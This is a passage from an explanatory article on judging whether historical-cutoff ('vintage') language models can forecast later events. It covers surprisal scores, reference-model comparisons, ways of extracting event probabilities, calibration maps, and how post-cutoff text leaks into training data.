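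The Polish models give a more extreme case. In the largest of them, "Druga wojna światowa", Polish for "second world war", scored 0.73 bits per byte, or roughly 15 bits in total. NKWD, the Polish initials of Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte, or roughly 33 bits in total. Everyday terms from the model's own period, before 1918, averaged 0.89 bits per byte, so the phrase for the Second World War was less surprising per byte than they were on average. The phrase scored low because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, so its score is not evidence of foresight.

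Rare words raise surprisal whether or not they are new. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how well surprisal predicts how original people find a metaphor, using eight sizes of Pythia, an open model. At every size, word frequency predicted the human ratings better than surprisal did. Surprisal followed word frequency most closely in the smaller models, and the correlation reached 0.95 early in the smallest model's training. Vintage models are small and trained on little text by present standards, so their scores may also depend heavily on how rare the words are.

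Averaging over a long text can also hide the words that matter. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can make a confident mistake on an input even when its average surprisal on that input is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a model could predict every word of a description well except the one that names the winner. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing two texts that differ in only a few words and measuring what share of the perplexity difference falls on those words. A similar breakdown of historical descriptions would show whether the extra surprisal falls on "invades" or on the names around it.

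### The case for the measure

Surprisal is still useful. It even avoids a flaw in yes/no forecasts for a list of events that all happened, where answering "100%" every time gets a perfect score. A language model can't assign a high probability to every text, because its probabilities over all possible texts must add up to one. At most 1,024 complete texts can have a surprisal of 10 bits or less, since each must have a probability of at least 1/1,024. If a model gives a high probability to a text it has never seen, it has to give less to others.

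A low surprisal doesn't necessarily show foresight. A model that has learned what headlines look like can lower the surprisal of "Germany invades Poland", "Poland invades Germany" and "Germany and Poland sign a treaty" all at once, by taking probability away from recipes and sermons. In a forecast, the probabilities of the possible outcomes of one question must add up to one, so a higher chance of war means a lower chance of peace. A language model spreads its probability over all text, so headlines about war and peace can both become more probable.

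There is better evidence that training on text can produce sensible probabilities for what the text means. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have had no chat training, are "remarkably calibrated" about the meaning of their own sampled answers. Roughly, if 70% of a model's answers to a question say the same thing in different words, that answer is right about 70% of the time. The result covers four sets of open-ended questions, and the paper's theory also predicts cases where calibration fails. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a vintage model questions, but the result concerns answers the model generates itself, so it doesn't justify treating the surprisal of someone else's sentence as the probability of an event.

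The strongest argument for the measure involves comparing two models on the same text. If model A and model B score the same description, then

A's surprisal − B's surprisal = difference in the event terms + difference in the wording terms

If two models handle the wording equally well, the difference between their scores depends only on how well they predicted the event. Suppose two vintage models, A and B, have the same cutoff and the same training books, but A is larger and scores 10 bits lower per description on thousands of events from the 1940s. A has predicted those texts better, giving each one about a thousand times the probability that B does. It may have a better idea of what would happen in the 1940s, or it may just be better at English. Scoring both models on unseen descriptions of events from before the cutoff would help, because a 10-bit gap there too would suggest that A is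 better at English.

### Comparing with a reference model

A second model used in this way is called a reference model. Reference models became important once researchers began measuring how quickly language models go out of date. Lazaridou and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that included 2018 and 2019. They tested both on articles from those two years.

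The researchers didn't rely on the older model's perplexity alone, because some months had longer articles, which raised it. Instead, they measured how much worse the older model did than the newer one in the same month. Over the whole period, the older model's perplexity was higher than the newer model's by 6% on one collection of news, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. The gap was wider for articles published longer after the older model's training data ended.

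Their breakdown by type of word helps in interpreting later curves of this kind. Common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline, but the model's predictions worsened fastest for proper nouns and numbers. They also worsened faster for articles on politics and sport than for those on lifestyle. When a new word appeared again in an article while its first mention was still in the model's memory, its perplexity fell from 695 to 76 because the model could copy it, even though the world had become no more predictable.

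Lazaridou and colleagues treated this as a problem of stale knowledge and recommended updating models more often. They had no reason to discuss forecasting. Vintage models show the same kind of rise, and people have started to ask whether a smaller rise means better foresight.

### The Lüshi-1840 study

Liu's October 2026 study of Lüshi-1840, the Classical Chinese model, is the most thorough attempt to find out what the rise depends on. Liu scored the model on year-by-year chronicles that historians compiled after 1840. The main one, the *Draft History of Qing*, was compiled from 1914 to 1927 and covers 1645 to 1911, so it describes events on both sides of the cutoff. Another, printed in 1873, covers the Ming dynasty from 1368 to 1644. Neither chronicle was in the training data, as far as Liu could tell, but many of the court records their compilers used were.

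For each period, Liu divided Lüshi-1840's bits per character by those of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern general-purpose model. Within the *Draft History*, the result was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840. The second figure is 1.38 times the first, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. Using four other modern models as the reference gave 1.38 or 1.39. The same calculation for modern general-purpose models gave between 0.99 and 1.01, so the later events were not simply harder to describe.

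Several people wrote the *Draft History*, and a change of author could have produced a false rise. So Liu repeated the comparison using only chapters drafted by one compiler, Wu Tingxie, and found a ratio of 1.40.

A ratio of 1.38 can't be converted directly into probabilities, because separating the surprise of the event from that of the wording requires subtraction. Measured as a difference, Lüshi-1840 was 0.30 bits per character better than Qwen for 1736 to 1820 and 1.51 worse after 1840. That is a change of 1.81 bits per character, or more than 400 bits over a full paragraph of 256 characters. Ten separate one-in-a-million events would account for only about 200 bits, so improbable events cannot be the main cause of the change.

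The rise also starts before 1840, which the cutoff alone can't explain. Relative to Qwen, the model's surprisal was lowest in the 1770s, at 0.88, then rose to 1.04 by the 1820s and 1.20 by the 1840s, and ended at 1.45. The training data may explain the early rise, because the court chronicles that dominate its Qing material stop in 1820, and officials did not compile those for the next reign until 1856.

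To test that explanation, Liu trained three smaller models with 294 million parameters each. The first had no books labelled as Qing, so its data effectively stopped in 1644. The second used the same books as Lüshi-1840. The third added later material to those books, mostly court records of the five remaining Qing reigns, which made the training file only 2.7% longer.

| Training data | Rise after 1840 (ratio) |
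|---|---|
| Up to 1644 | 1.09 |
| Up to 1840 | 1.33 |
| Up to 1840, plus later records | 1.16 |

The added records removed about half of the excess, but only in the years they covered. Scores for the models with and without them stayed within 2% of each other in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, then separated in the 1820s, where the new records begin. A further check came from an early version of the extended model that was accidentally missing the records for 1821 to 1861. Its scores were 5 to 10% worse from the 1820s to the 1850s and almost unchanged in other decades.

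Liu concludes that the surprise score measures how much of a given year's record a model trained on. Counts of shared phrases support this. For passages about events up to 1820, 17% of six-character sequences also occur in the training text. The share falls to 13% for the 1820s, 9% for the 1840s, and between 2% and 4% after that.

The remaining half of the rise has no settled explanation. Even the extended model had less material on the late Qing than on earlier periods, and Qwen's knowledge of the late Qing may be especially strong. Liu could not separate these two possible causes.

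The model that stops in 1644 has a low ratio because its surprisal on the Qing chronicle was already high long before 1840 and hardly rose afterward. A flat curve can mean that a model predicts the later period well or that it predicts the earlier one badly. Luo and colleagues' results include a similar case. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has an 1875 cutoff, showed the smallest rise at its cutoff of the vintage models, but it could not correctly identify a single event from before 1875.

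The same series also shows how a comparison between two models can mislead. On events after 1840, the surprise score of the model that stops in 1644 was 17% higher than that of the model that stops in 1840, although neither had the records for those years. Liu attributes the difference to the later model's familiarity with Qing official prose. The later model may also have been better at predicting the empire's direction, but the score can't separate the two effects, so the difference doesn't show that the later model was better at forecasting.

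Changing the book while keeping the years fixed had an equally large effect. An earlier version of Lüshi, whose data effectively ended in 1644, scored 1.04 relative to Qwen on the Ming chronicle's account of 1616 to 1643 and 1.27 on the Qing history's account of the same years.

### Reading talkie's curve

The talkie chart rises after 1930 and later plateaus, but it includes no reference model for comparison. Levine and colleagues had trained a modern twin of talkie with the same architecture, and subtracting the twin's scores from talkie's would remove whatever makes some decades' descriptions harder for any model.

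Luo and colleagues included a modern model, Llama 3.1, in their version of the test, and its flat curve suggests that recent events are not harder in general. In their appendix, Llama's score rises from 0.855 bits per byte to 1.214 for the 38 events in their list that came after its own 2023 cutoff. The second score is 1.42 times the first, and talkie's ratio at its 1930 cutoff was 1.41. With 38 events the match may be luck, but it suggests that talkie's rise is what an ordinary language model shows on events after its training data ends.

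At least five things could shape talkie's curve, and each calls for a different control.

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Replace names with phrases such as "the president", or leave them out of the score | The rise shrinks |
| Changed style | Rewrite every description in the prose of 1930 | The rise shrinks |
| Topic mix | Compare elections with elections and wars with wars | The rise shrinks within each topic |
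| Leakage | Remove suspect documents and train again | Later events become more surprising |
| Real anticipation | Score equally familiar descriptions of things that could have happened but did not | The real events score lower |

New names would explain the curve's rise and plateau well, without any forecasting. Roosevelt, Hitler, Stalin and Churchill were all public figures before 1931, so many descriptions of the 1930s and 1940s use names that were already in talkie's books. By the 1960s most of that generation had gone, and dozens of countries were new or had new names. The surprise from names would rise as the old ones dropped out, then level off once few were left.

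Style can clearly change these scores a lot. *Chronologic* found that modern models can do worse than chance at picking the authentic period answer when the answers are long, because style then decides which one looks likely. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) reports that telling modern models the period in a short prompt cut their surprisal at old Italian texts by about 60%. But talkie seems less sensitive to style than other vintage models. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, and talkie's barely changed. If the *New York Times* wrote its entries on the 1880s and the 1960s in the same modern style, style would also raise the whole curve without making it slope.

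Nobody seems to have checked the mix of topics. If the entries for the 1960s have more space flights and fewer royal deaths than those for the 1900s, the average could rise even if neither topic became harder to predict. Politics and sport went out of date faster than lifestyle in Lazaridou and colleagues' data, and anniversary features contain a lot of politics.

Leakage has the opposite effect, because a model trained on accounts of later events gives those events lower surprise scores. It may help explain why the rise is steepest some twenty years after the cutoff. Talkie can name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the New Deal laws, so its training data evidently included some text about the 1930s. Liu's experiment suggests that a small amount of text can have a large effect if it is closely related to the test material.

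The last possible explanation is real anticipation. A model with some foresight should predict the near future better than the distant future, until its forecasts are no better than guesses from a general idea of what history is like. Its surprisal would therefore rise and then level off, just as it would if new names were the only cause, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the shape of the curve.

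In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's surprise score rose by 0.47 bits per byte at the cutoff. Most of that rise must come from the wording of the descriptions, including the names, and from whether anyone would have thought to write such a sentence at all. The probability of the events themselves explains much less. If the model's probability for the typical event had fallen from 50% to 1%, the score for an 80-byte description would have risen by 0.07 bits per byte, about 15% of the actual rise. Even a fall from 50% to one in a million would account for only half. The event's probability affects the score more in shorter descriptions, but at 40 bytes the fall to 1% still explains less than a third of the rise.

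## Getting an event probability out of a language model

Most of a description's surprisal comes from its wording, so a single score is almost no guide to the event's probability. A researcher can get a better estimate by comparing descriptions of rival outcomes, reading off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question, asking the model to state a probability, or sampling many continuations and counting how often the event happens in them.

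The requirements for each route depend on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. An instruction-tuned model, such as the chat version of talkie, has been trained further to answer requests.

### Comparing paired descriptions

The American presidential election of November 1932 came nearly two years after talkie's cutoff. Suppose a researcher gives a vintage model a passage about American politics at the end of 1930 and scores two continuations, "The Republican candidate won the election of 1932" and "The Democratic candidate won the election of 1932". The two differ by one word, so most of the surprisal due to wording cancels when their scores are compared.

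Say the Republican sentence costs 40 bits and the Democratic one 42. Every extra bit halves the probability, so the odds are

2^(42 − 40) = 4 to 1

in favour of the Republican, or 80%. (This ignores third parties.)

Some of that lead may have nothing to do with 1932, since "Republican candidate" could be the more common phrase. To check, the researcher scores both sentences again in a neutral context, such as a bare newspaper heading without the passage. If the Republican sentence also leads by 1 bit there, subtracting that bit leaves 1 of the original 2, so the corrected odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

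In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction of this kind for multiple-choice tests. They divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral string, such as "the answer is:".

By Bayes' rule, the corrected ratio measures how far the passage shifts the odds, so a forecaster also needs starting odds. The figure of 67% assumes that the parties started level. But Republicans had won twelve of the sixteen presidential elections from 1868 to 1928, which gives odds of 3 to 1. If the 1 bit in the neutral context reflects that record and not the phrase, subtracting it removes the base rate, and the uncorrected 80% was the better answer. A researcher could also put the historical record back by hand, multiplying 2 to 1 by 3 to 1 to get 6 to 1, or 86%. The four scores alone can't determine whether 67%, 80% or 86%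 is right.

### What distorts the comparison

The correction was meant for a different problem, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the listed answers are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over all possible answers, not just the listed ones, so "Bathtub" takes much of the probability that "Whirlpool bath" might have had. "Puddle" can then be the most probable answer on the list even if the model gives most of its probability to baths.

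The same thing can happen in the election example. Suppose there are four equally common ways to report a Democratic win and only one to report a Republican win. If each Democratic wording has a surprisal of 42 bits, the four together have a surprisal of 40 bits, the same as the Republican wording, so the odds are even. The 80% for a Republican win came entirely from scoring only one of the four Democratic wordings. Using two sentences that differ by a single word gives some protection, because most alternative wordings of one sentence have a counterpart for the other.

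Dividing by the neutral probability helps on average but not always. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58% and lowered it on another from 74% to 63%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, a 2023 reply to this work, gives a condition under which competition is harmless. If the total probability of all unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two listed ones, competition cannot change which listed answer ranks first. This check is useful for one-word answers but not for whole sentences, because a sentence with a surprisal of 40 bits has a probability of less than one in a trillion, and nearly all the probability is on unlisted text.

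The second distortion is reporting bias, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013. People write about what is unusual and seldom record that nothing happened. As Holtzman and colleagues put it, language models "only model what people are likely to write".

A language model can overestimate the probability of war because people write more about wars than about crises that end peacefully. Suppose one of twenty diplomatic crises leads to war. If newspapers and historians describe the war a hundred times and each peaceful ending twice, there will be 100 descriptions of war and 38 of peace. A model that has learned this text perfectly will give war a probability of 72%, when the real rate was 5%. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each outcome doesn't correct the error, because the peaceful endings are still underrepresented in the text.

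Comparing descriptions of the outcomes is safer for elections, court verdicts and football matches, because newspapers report the result whoever wins. For a question like "Will Germany and Poland be at war before the end of 1939?", the absence of war is hardly ever news, so a researcher should test the comparison on other questions before trusting it.

### Reading the probability of "yes" and "no"

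A yes-or-no question covers both outcomes in one prompt, so the model only has to supply the answer. The researcher ends the prompt with "Will the Republican candidate win the presidential election of 1932? Answer:" and checks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If "yes" has a probability of 57% and "no" has 38%, the forecast is 57/(57 + 38), or 60%. Assigning the remaining 5% entirely to one side would only move the forecast to 57% or 62%.

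An instruction-tuned model needs only the question and a request to answer in one word. A base model usually needs several example questions with answers first, or it may continue with another question or a paragraph of commentary. Examples from before the cutoff don't reveal anything about later events. They should include equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, because the model may otherwise favor the more common one.

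Models can also lean towards one answer whatever the question. On a test that asks yes/no questions about short passages, the smallest GPT-3 model in Holtzman and colleagues' study was right 58.5% of the time. Choosing the answer the model rated more probable without the passage or the question would have been right 62.2% of the time. A simple check is to ask about a Democratic win as well, since the two forecasts should add up to about 100%.

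There is some reason to expect this method to give good probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* cites strong evidence that base models are calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions, and explains why training might make them so. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering those probabilities, an easy improvement that training should make.

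But training can only correct mistakes that the training text reveals. No book from before 1931 reports who won in 1932, so nothing in the training penalized overconfidence about it. The paper's argument applies only to test questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text, and questions about an unseen future may not qualify.

A 25% "yes" from the model also doesn't mean that a quarter of informed people in 1930 would have said yes. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with people who had supplied the next word for 3,085 unfinished sentences, with at least a hundred people for each. The best-matching model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had supplied. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the model learned from documents and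 not from people filling in blanks.

The method extends to more than two answers. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) measured the surprisal of every point on scales such as 1 to 9 instead of having the model write an answer. The resulting curve shows how strongly the model prefers one rating, and it tended to be flatter for ambiguous items. Katz used this for tasks such as detecting figurative language. Nobody seems to have tried it on a vintage model's forecasts, though a scale of "chances in ten" would be easy to set up.

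### Asking for a number

The most direct method is to ask the model for a percentage. An instruction-tuned model will usually give one, but a base model needs examples in the prompt that end in numbers. For a model trained on old books, betting odds may be more natural than percentages.

The number is still generated text. A model may write "10%" partly because round numbers are common, and the printed figure hides what else it might have written. Soru and Marshall (2025) dealt with this in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*. They looked at all the numbers the model might have given and averaged them, weighting each by its token probability. If a model gives "10" a probability of 60%, "20" a probability of 30% and "50" a probability of 10%, its top answer is 10% but the weighted average is

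0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 17%

So the log probabilities in the title belong to candidate forecasts. The researchers did not score descriptions of events.

Their system wrote 150 forecasts of its own on 15 topics in February 2024, and they checked the outcomes that October. After dropping events that had already happened, they used half of the rest to adjust the probabilities and tested on the remaining 72. The system's average Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o asked directly and 0.250 for always forecasting 50%.

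The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the weighting helped. The system also searched for news and adjusted its probabilities to past outcomes, while plain GPT-4o did neither. Four confident answers going the other way would erase the gap of 0.05 over 72 questions. Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline if most of the events turned out the same way, and the paper gives no score for always predicting the base rate. The dates are also a problem, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the probabilities must be later than the forecasts, and the paper does not state that the news search stopped in February.

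Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities more directly in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They tested small open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a related news item. Neither measure was clearly better, and both matched the human forecasts poorly. However, their token measure was the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer, which partly reflects how predictable the phrasing was. They also judged the models against the crowd's forecasts rather than actual outcomes.

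### Sampling and counting

With sampling, the researcher doesn't have to choose a wording for the outcome. The researcher writes the opening of a text that should report the result, such as a newspaper summary dated November 1932, and has the model finish it a thousand times. Completions that say "Mr. Hoover is returned" or "the Republicans keep the White House" both count as Republican wins.

Suppose that out of 1,000 continuations, 640 have a Republican win, 240 have a Democratic win and 120 never reach the result. The forecast is 640/880, or 73%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 samples, the standard error would be about 5 points. It covers only the error in estimating the model's own distribution, so more samples would not correct a bad forecast. The number of continuations without a result also needs reporting, because if it were large, the estimate would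 depend on an unusual subset.

Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the most probable tokens, and it has to be 1 for the counts to reflect the model's probabilities. At 0.5, two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% would be sampled about 94% and 6% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* provides the best evidence for counting. It used another language model to reduce each sampled answer to a short form before counting, and found that base models were well calibrated. This held for models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from four families, as long as they answered in a word or a sentence. Models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering or had been instruction-tuned.

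The paper's explanation is that a model must predict, before it starts writing, how often it will end up at each answer. It can do this for a short answer like "Paris", but not for the result of a long chain of reasoning it has not yet written. Forecasters therefore face a trade-off, because reasoning and instruction tuning are also standard ways to make a model more useful.

Counting solves the problem of different wordings of the same event competing for probability, but it doesn't correct for reporting bias, because a model trained mostly on text about wars will also generate mostly text about wars.

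| Route | Needs from a base model | Needs from an instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Paired descriptions | Token probabilities and a lead-in that resembles its training text | Token probabilities, which tuning may have shifted |
| "Yes" and "no" | Token probabilities and several answered questions | Token probabilities and a request for one word |
| A stated number | Examples that end in numbers | Only the question |
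| Sampling and counting | An opening that leads to the outcome | The same question many times, and a check on calibration |

### BrainBench

The best-known test of paired descriptions, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), examined whether models could predict the results of experiments. It paired abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 with copies in which the findings were altered, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stayed the same. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered copies, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

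Each prompt contained one version, preceded by a line telling the model it was a neuroscientist. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The 171 human experts saw both versions together and picked one.

On the 200 pairs written by neuroscientists, the models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%, where guessing would get 50%. The experts' accuracy rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for the item. Base models did better than their chat versions.

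The researchers also ranked each model's choices by the size of the perplexity gap, as a measure of confidence, and found that choices with larger gaps were more often right. They call this calibration, but it shows only that the gap helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to what forecasters call discrimination.

The perplexity gap between the real and altered versions of an abstract doesn't translate directly into reliable odds. Suppose a 300-token abstract has a perplexity of 10.0 in the real version and 10.2 in the altered one. Over 300 tokens, that difference adds up to about 8.6 bits, or odds of 380 to 1 for the real version. If such odds were reliable, the models would be wrong about 0.3% of the time for gaps of this size, but they were wrong far more often.

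A correct choice shows more foresight than a low score on a single description, because the model had to pick the true outcome over a false one. Leakage doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers also trained a small, specialized model from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which gave it a knowledge cutoff, and it beat the experts too. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) develops that experiment.

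However, the scientists who wrote the real abstracts already knew their results. They may have described the background and methods in a way that leads up to the finding, so an altered finding would fit less well. Accuracy fell a lot when the models saw only the passage with the results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models drew on the methods, but losing hints in the framing would also lower accuracy. The team knew about a version of this problem, since its instructions to GPT-4 warned against changes that the rest of the abstract would give away.

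BrainBench shows that models can tell real findings from altered ones, but it did not have them estimate the probability of a particular experimental result. The researchers also did not preregister the study. A fairer test would use several possible results and a plan written before the experiment.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity on the test abstracts than models trained on normal text, but they chose correctly at least as often. The score depends on the difference in perplexity within each pair of abstracts, so a model can be worse at predicting text overall and still score as well.

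The same three researchers, with Xu, corrected their comparison of the perplexities in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo et al., 2025). They prove that a true probability distribution gives a text the same perplexity in any reading order. Their earlier comparison had left out a start-of-text marker and used a different tokenizer for the reversed papers. After fixing both faults, they trained 27 new models. Forward and backward perplexities now had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward ones were still consistently lower, and models trained on scrambled text did much worse. A trained model's probabilities therefore depend partly on the order in which it reads, which is another reason to treat a difference of a bit or two with caution.

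There is also evidence that the perplexity gap is useful in practice. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined the choices of three Llama 2 chat models with those of human experts on the pairs that GPT-4 had written. Adding a human improved every team of models. When the researchers ignored each member's confidence, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams without one.

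### Three numbers that can disagree

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) distinguishes between the probability that a model will write certain phrases, the number it prints when asked, and the probability that the evidence supports (the posterior). In one example, a patient may need urgent care. A model might give "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15% under one prompt, then 20% and 40% under a reworded prompt with the same evidence. The two phrases mean the same thing, and the total probability of writing either one is 60% both times, but the posterior for urgent care could still be 51%.

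In one test, Dixon used 200 short market commentaries, each with a hand-checked reference label. The phrase probabilities pointed to the right label 88.5% of the time and the same model's printed numbers 81.5% of the time. The phrase probabilities also had better Brier and log scores. This result favours phrase probabilities more clearly than Yuan and colleagues' did, perhaps because Dixon scored whole phrases and grouped them by meaning. The test did not measure forecasting, since neither the labels nor the scores involved later market movements.

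A second test used simulated cases for which Dixon could calculate the posterior exactly. Before any adjustment, the model's uncertainty about its words had almost no correlation with the uncertainty of the posterior. After learning the relationship between the two from 240 cases, the method closely recovered the posteriors of 100 new cases for both models tested. Changing the order of the evidence affected the results, but paraphrasing it had little effect.

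Researchers have no exact posterior to compare a vintage model's forecasts with. Nobody knows, for example, how probable a Democratic win was given the evidence of 1930. Researchers can only collect many forecasts and compare them with outcomes, which can also help them turn raw scores into usable probabilities.

### Calibration maps

The correction applied to David's reversed forecasts is a simple calibration map, a rule that replaces each raw number with a corrected one. To build one for a model, a researcher needs a set of settled questions with their outcomes and the model's raw answers.

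Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, describe the usual methods. Histogram binning replaces every forecast in a range, such as 80% to 90%, with the share of those events that happened. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, so a higher raw forecast cannot end up with a lower corrected one. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve:

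corrected log-odds = a + b × raw score

It needs only two numbers, a and b, so it is the safest choice when there are few questions. It also solves the problem of the 380-to-1 abstract, because the raw score can be the difference in bits between two descriptions, and b will be small if most of that difference is noise.

The researcher has to test the map on questions that weren't used to fit it, because a flexible map can fit its training questions perfectly. For instance, if the model gave 37% to only one training question and that event happened, the map could learn that everything the model puts at 37% happens. Dai and colleagues split their questions by date. They trained on 7,824 questions settled before April 2025, chose settings using 1,917 from the following months, and tested on 1,614 settled between August 2025 and January 2026. This is stricter than a random split, which Soru and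 Marshall appear to have used, because the map has to work on questions from a later period.

A map's only input is the raw number, so it can't create discrimination, just as no correction could separate the events that Clara put at 40%. In Murphy's formula, the map changes the number attached to each group of questions but not which questions are in it, so the share of events that happened in each group stays the same, and so does discrimination. If the map gives two groups the same number, they merge, which can lower discrimination but not raise it.

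Dixon's second paper of 2026, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, makes the same point about phrase probabilities. If two different posteriors lead to the same probabilities over phrases, no amount of data on those phrases can show which posterior produced them, whatever the method.

The calibrator that Dai and colleagues built did improve discrimination, but only because it is a second forecaster with information of its own. It is a small language model that reads both the question and the raw forecast, and it was trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes. Using it on a vintage model would defeat the purpose, because it was built from Llama 3.2, whose training text repeatedly covers the 1932 election.

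Fitting a simple map on events from before 1931 can also make the model's forecasts overconfident. The training text may describe many of those events, in which case the model's answers will be right more often than real forecasts would be. Fitting the map on questions from 1931 to 1935 and testing it on questions from 1936 to 1940 avoids this problem. The fit does use some outcomes from after the cutoff, but only to set a and b, and two numbers are too few to encode the result of any particular election.

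## Checking whether the model already knew the outcome

A model's training text can reveal an election result, which the two numbers in a calibration map can't do. Leakage is any route by which information about an outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers. Economists call the resulting error lookahead bias.

A small leak is enough to produce a respectable score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which turn out to be "yes". It has read the answers to 100 of them and gives those a correct 0% or 100%. It knows nothing about the other 900 and says 50%. Its average Brier score is

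0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225

A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the model appears to have modest skill, about what people might hope for from a small vintage model. Murphy's formula doesn't reveal the leak. The calibration error is zero because half of the events forecast at 50% happened, and the discrimination term of 0.025 comes entirely from the 100 answers in the model's training data.

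Someone who looked through the individual forecasts would notice a hundred perfect answers. Vaguer memories are harder to spot because no single answer looks suspicious. If half-remembered facts move a forecast only from 50% to 75% in the right direction, about 133 such forecasts produce the same score of 0.225.

### Leaks in the training text

Misdated documents can expose a vintage model to text from after its cutoff, and document dates are often wrong. Szymon Kocur, who built the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, started from nearly 300,000 documents that library catalogues dated to 1800–1918. The word "hitler" appeared in 331 of them. Thirteen others were scans from a lending collection that holds modern, copyrighted editions, and their catalogue date fields showed no sign of a problem. Kocur removed 3,733 documents before training, mostly because they showed signs of later text.

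A catalogue's date for a work can also be wrong for the text itself, for example when the text is a later translation. Kocur sorted one source, an online library of Polish literature, by the literary period of each work. A closer look after training found 90 documents that were certainly from after the cutoff, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They made up only 0.04% of the text.

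Old books also pick up later prefaces, footnotes and library stamps. Luo and colleagues point out that TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on text from London between 1800 and 1875, still writes "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern introduction that explains how a war ended can enter the training text in the same way. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits from the training text for TypewriterLM. Rules like these work on short, repetitive text but are unlikely to catch a well-written modern preface.

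Serials caused the clearest leaks in TypewriterLM. Library records often date a journal by the year the series began, so later volumes can pass a date filter. Luo and colleagues asked their model, which has a 1913 cutoff, when Czecho-Slovakia was founded, and it answered 1918. They traced the answer to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

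The model dated the Czechoslovak republic to 27 November, while the passage in the training text gives 18 October. A leaked memory can still be useful when it is inaccurate. The wrong day would help a forecaster in 1913 as much as the right one in predicting whether Bohemia would leave Austria by 1920.

Text recognition, which turns page scans into text, can add mistakes. Older systems mostly misread characters. In a Polish encyclopedia, 1289 became 1989, which looks like a leak but isn't one. Newer systems built on modern language models pose a more serious risk because they can fill an illegible gap with something that only a later reader would expect. Such gaps are common. Kocur tried to correct twenty scanned passages by hand but gave up on nine because columns had run together or text was missing. Nobody seems to have traced a particular leaked fact to a recognition system filling a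 gap. Levine and colleagues are developing a "vintage" recognition system to improve their transcriptions, which should avoid the problem if they train it only on old text.

The best-known leak is in Levine and colleagues' own model, Talkie, which has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. It listed his laws as the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a good guesser might have come up with his name, but nobody could have guessed the names of the laws. Talkie dated the last two to 1935, but Congress passed both in 1933, so its recall is imprecise here too. Levine and colleagues present the answer as an example of imperfect filtering.

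Even a collection with perfect dates can leak information about later events through the choice of texts. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give the example of a model trained on old news about companies that still exist today. Small companies with bad results often closed and are missing from the data, so the model learns that small companies did better than they really did. A vintage model may have a similar bias, which no date filter can remove, if libraries kept and scanned the books of people who later became important.

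### Leaks from chat training

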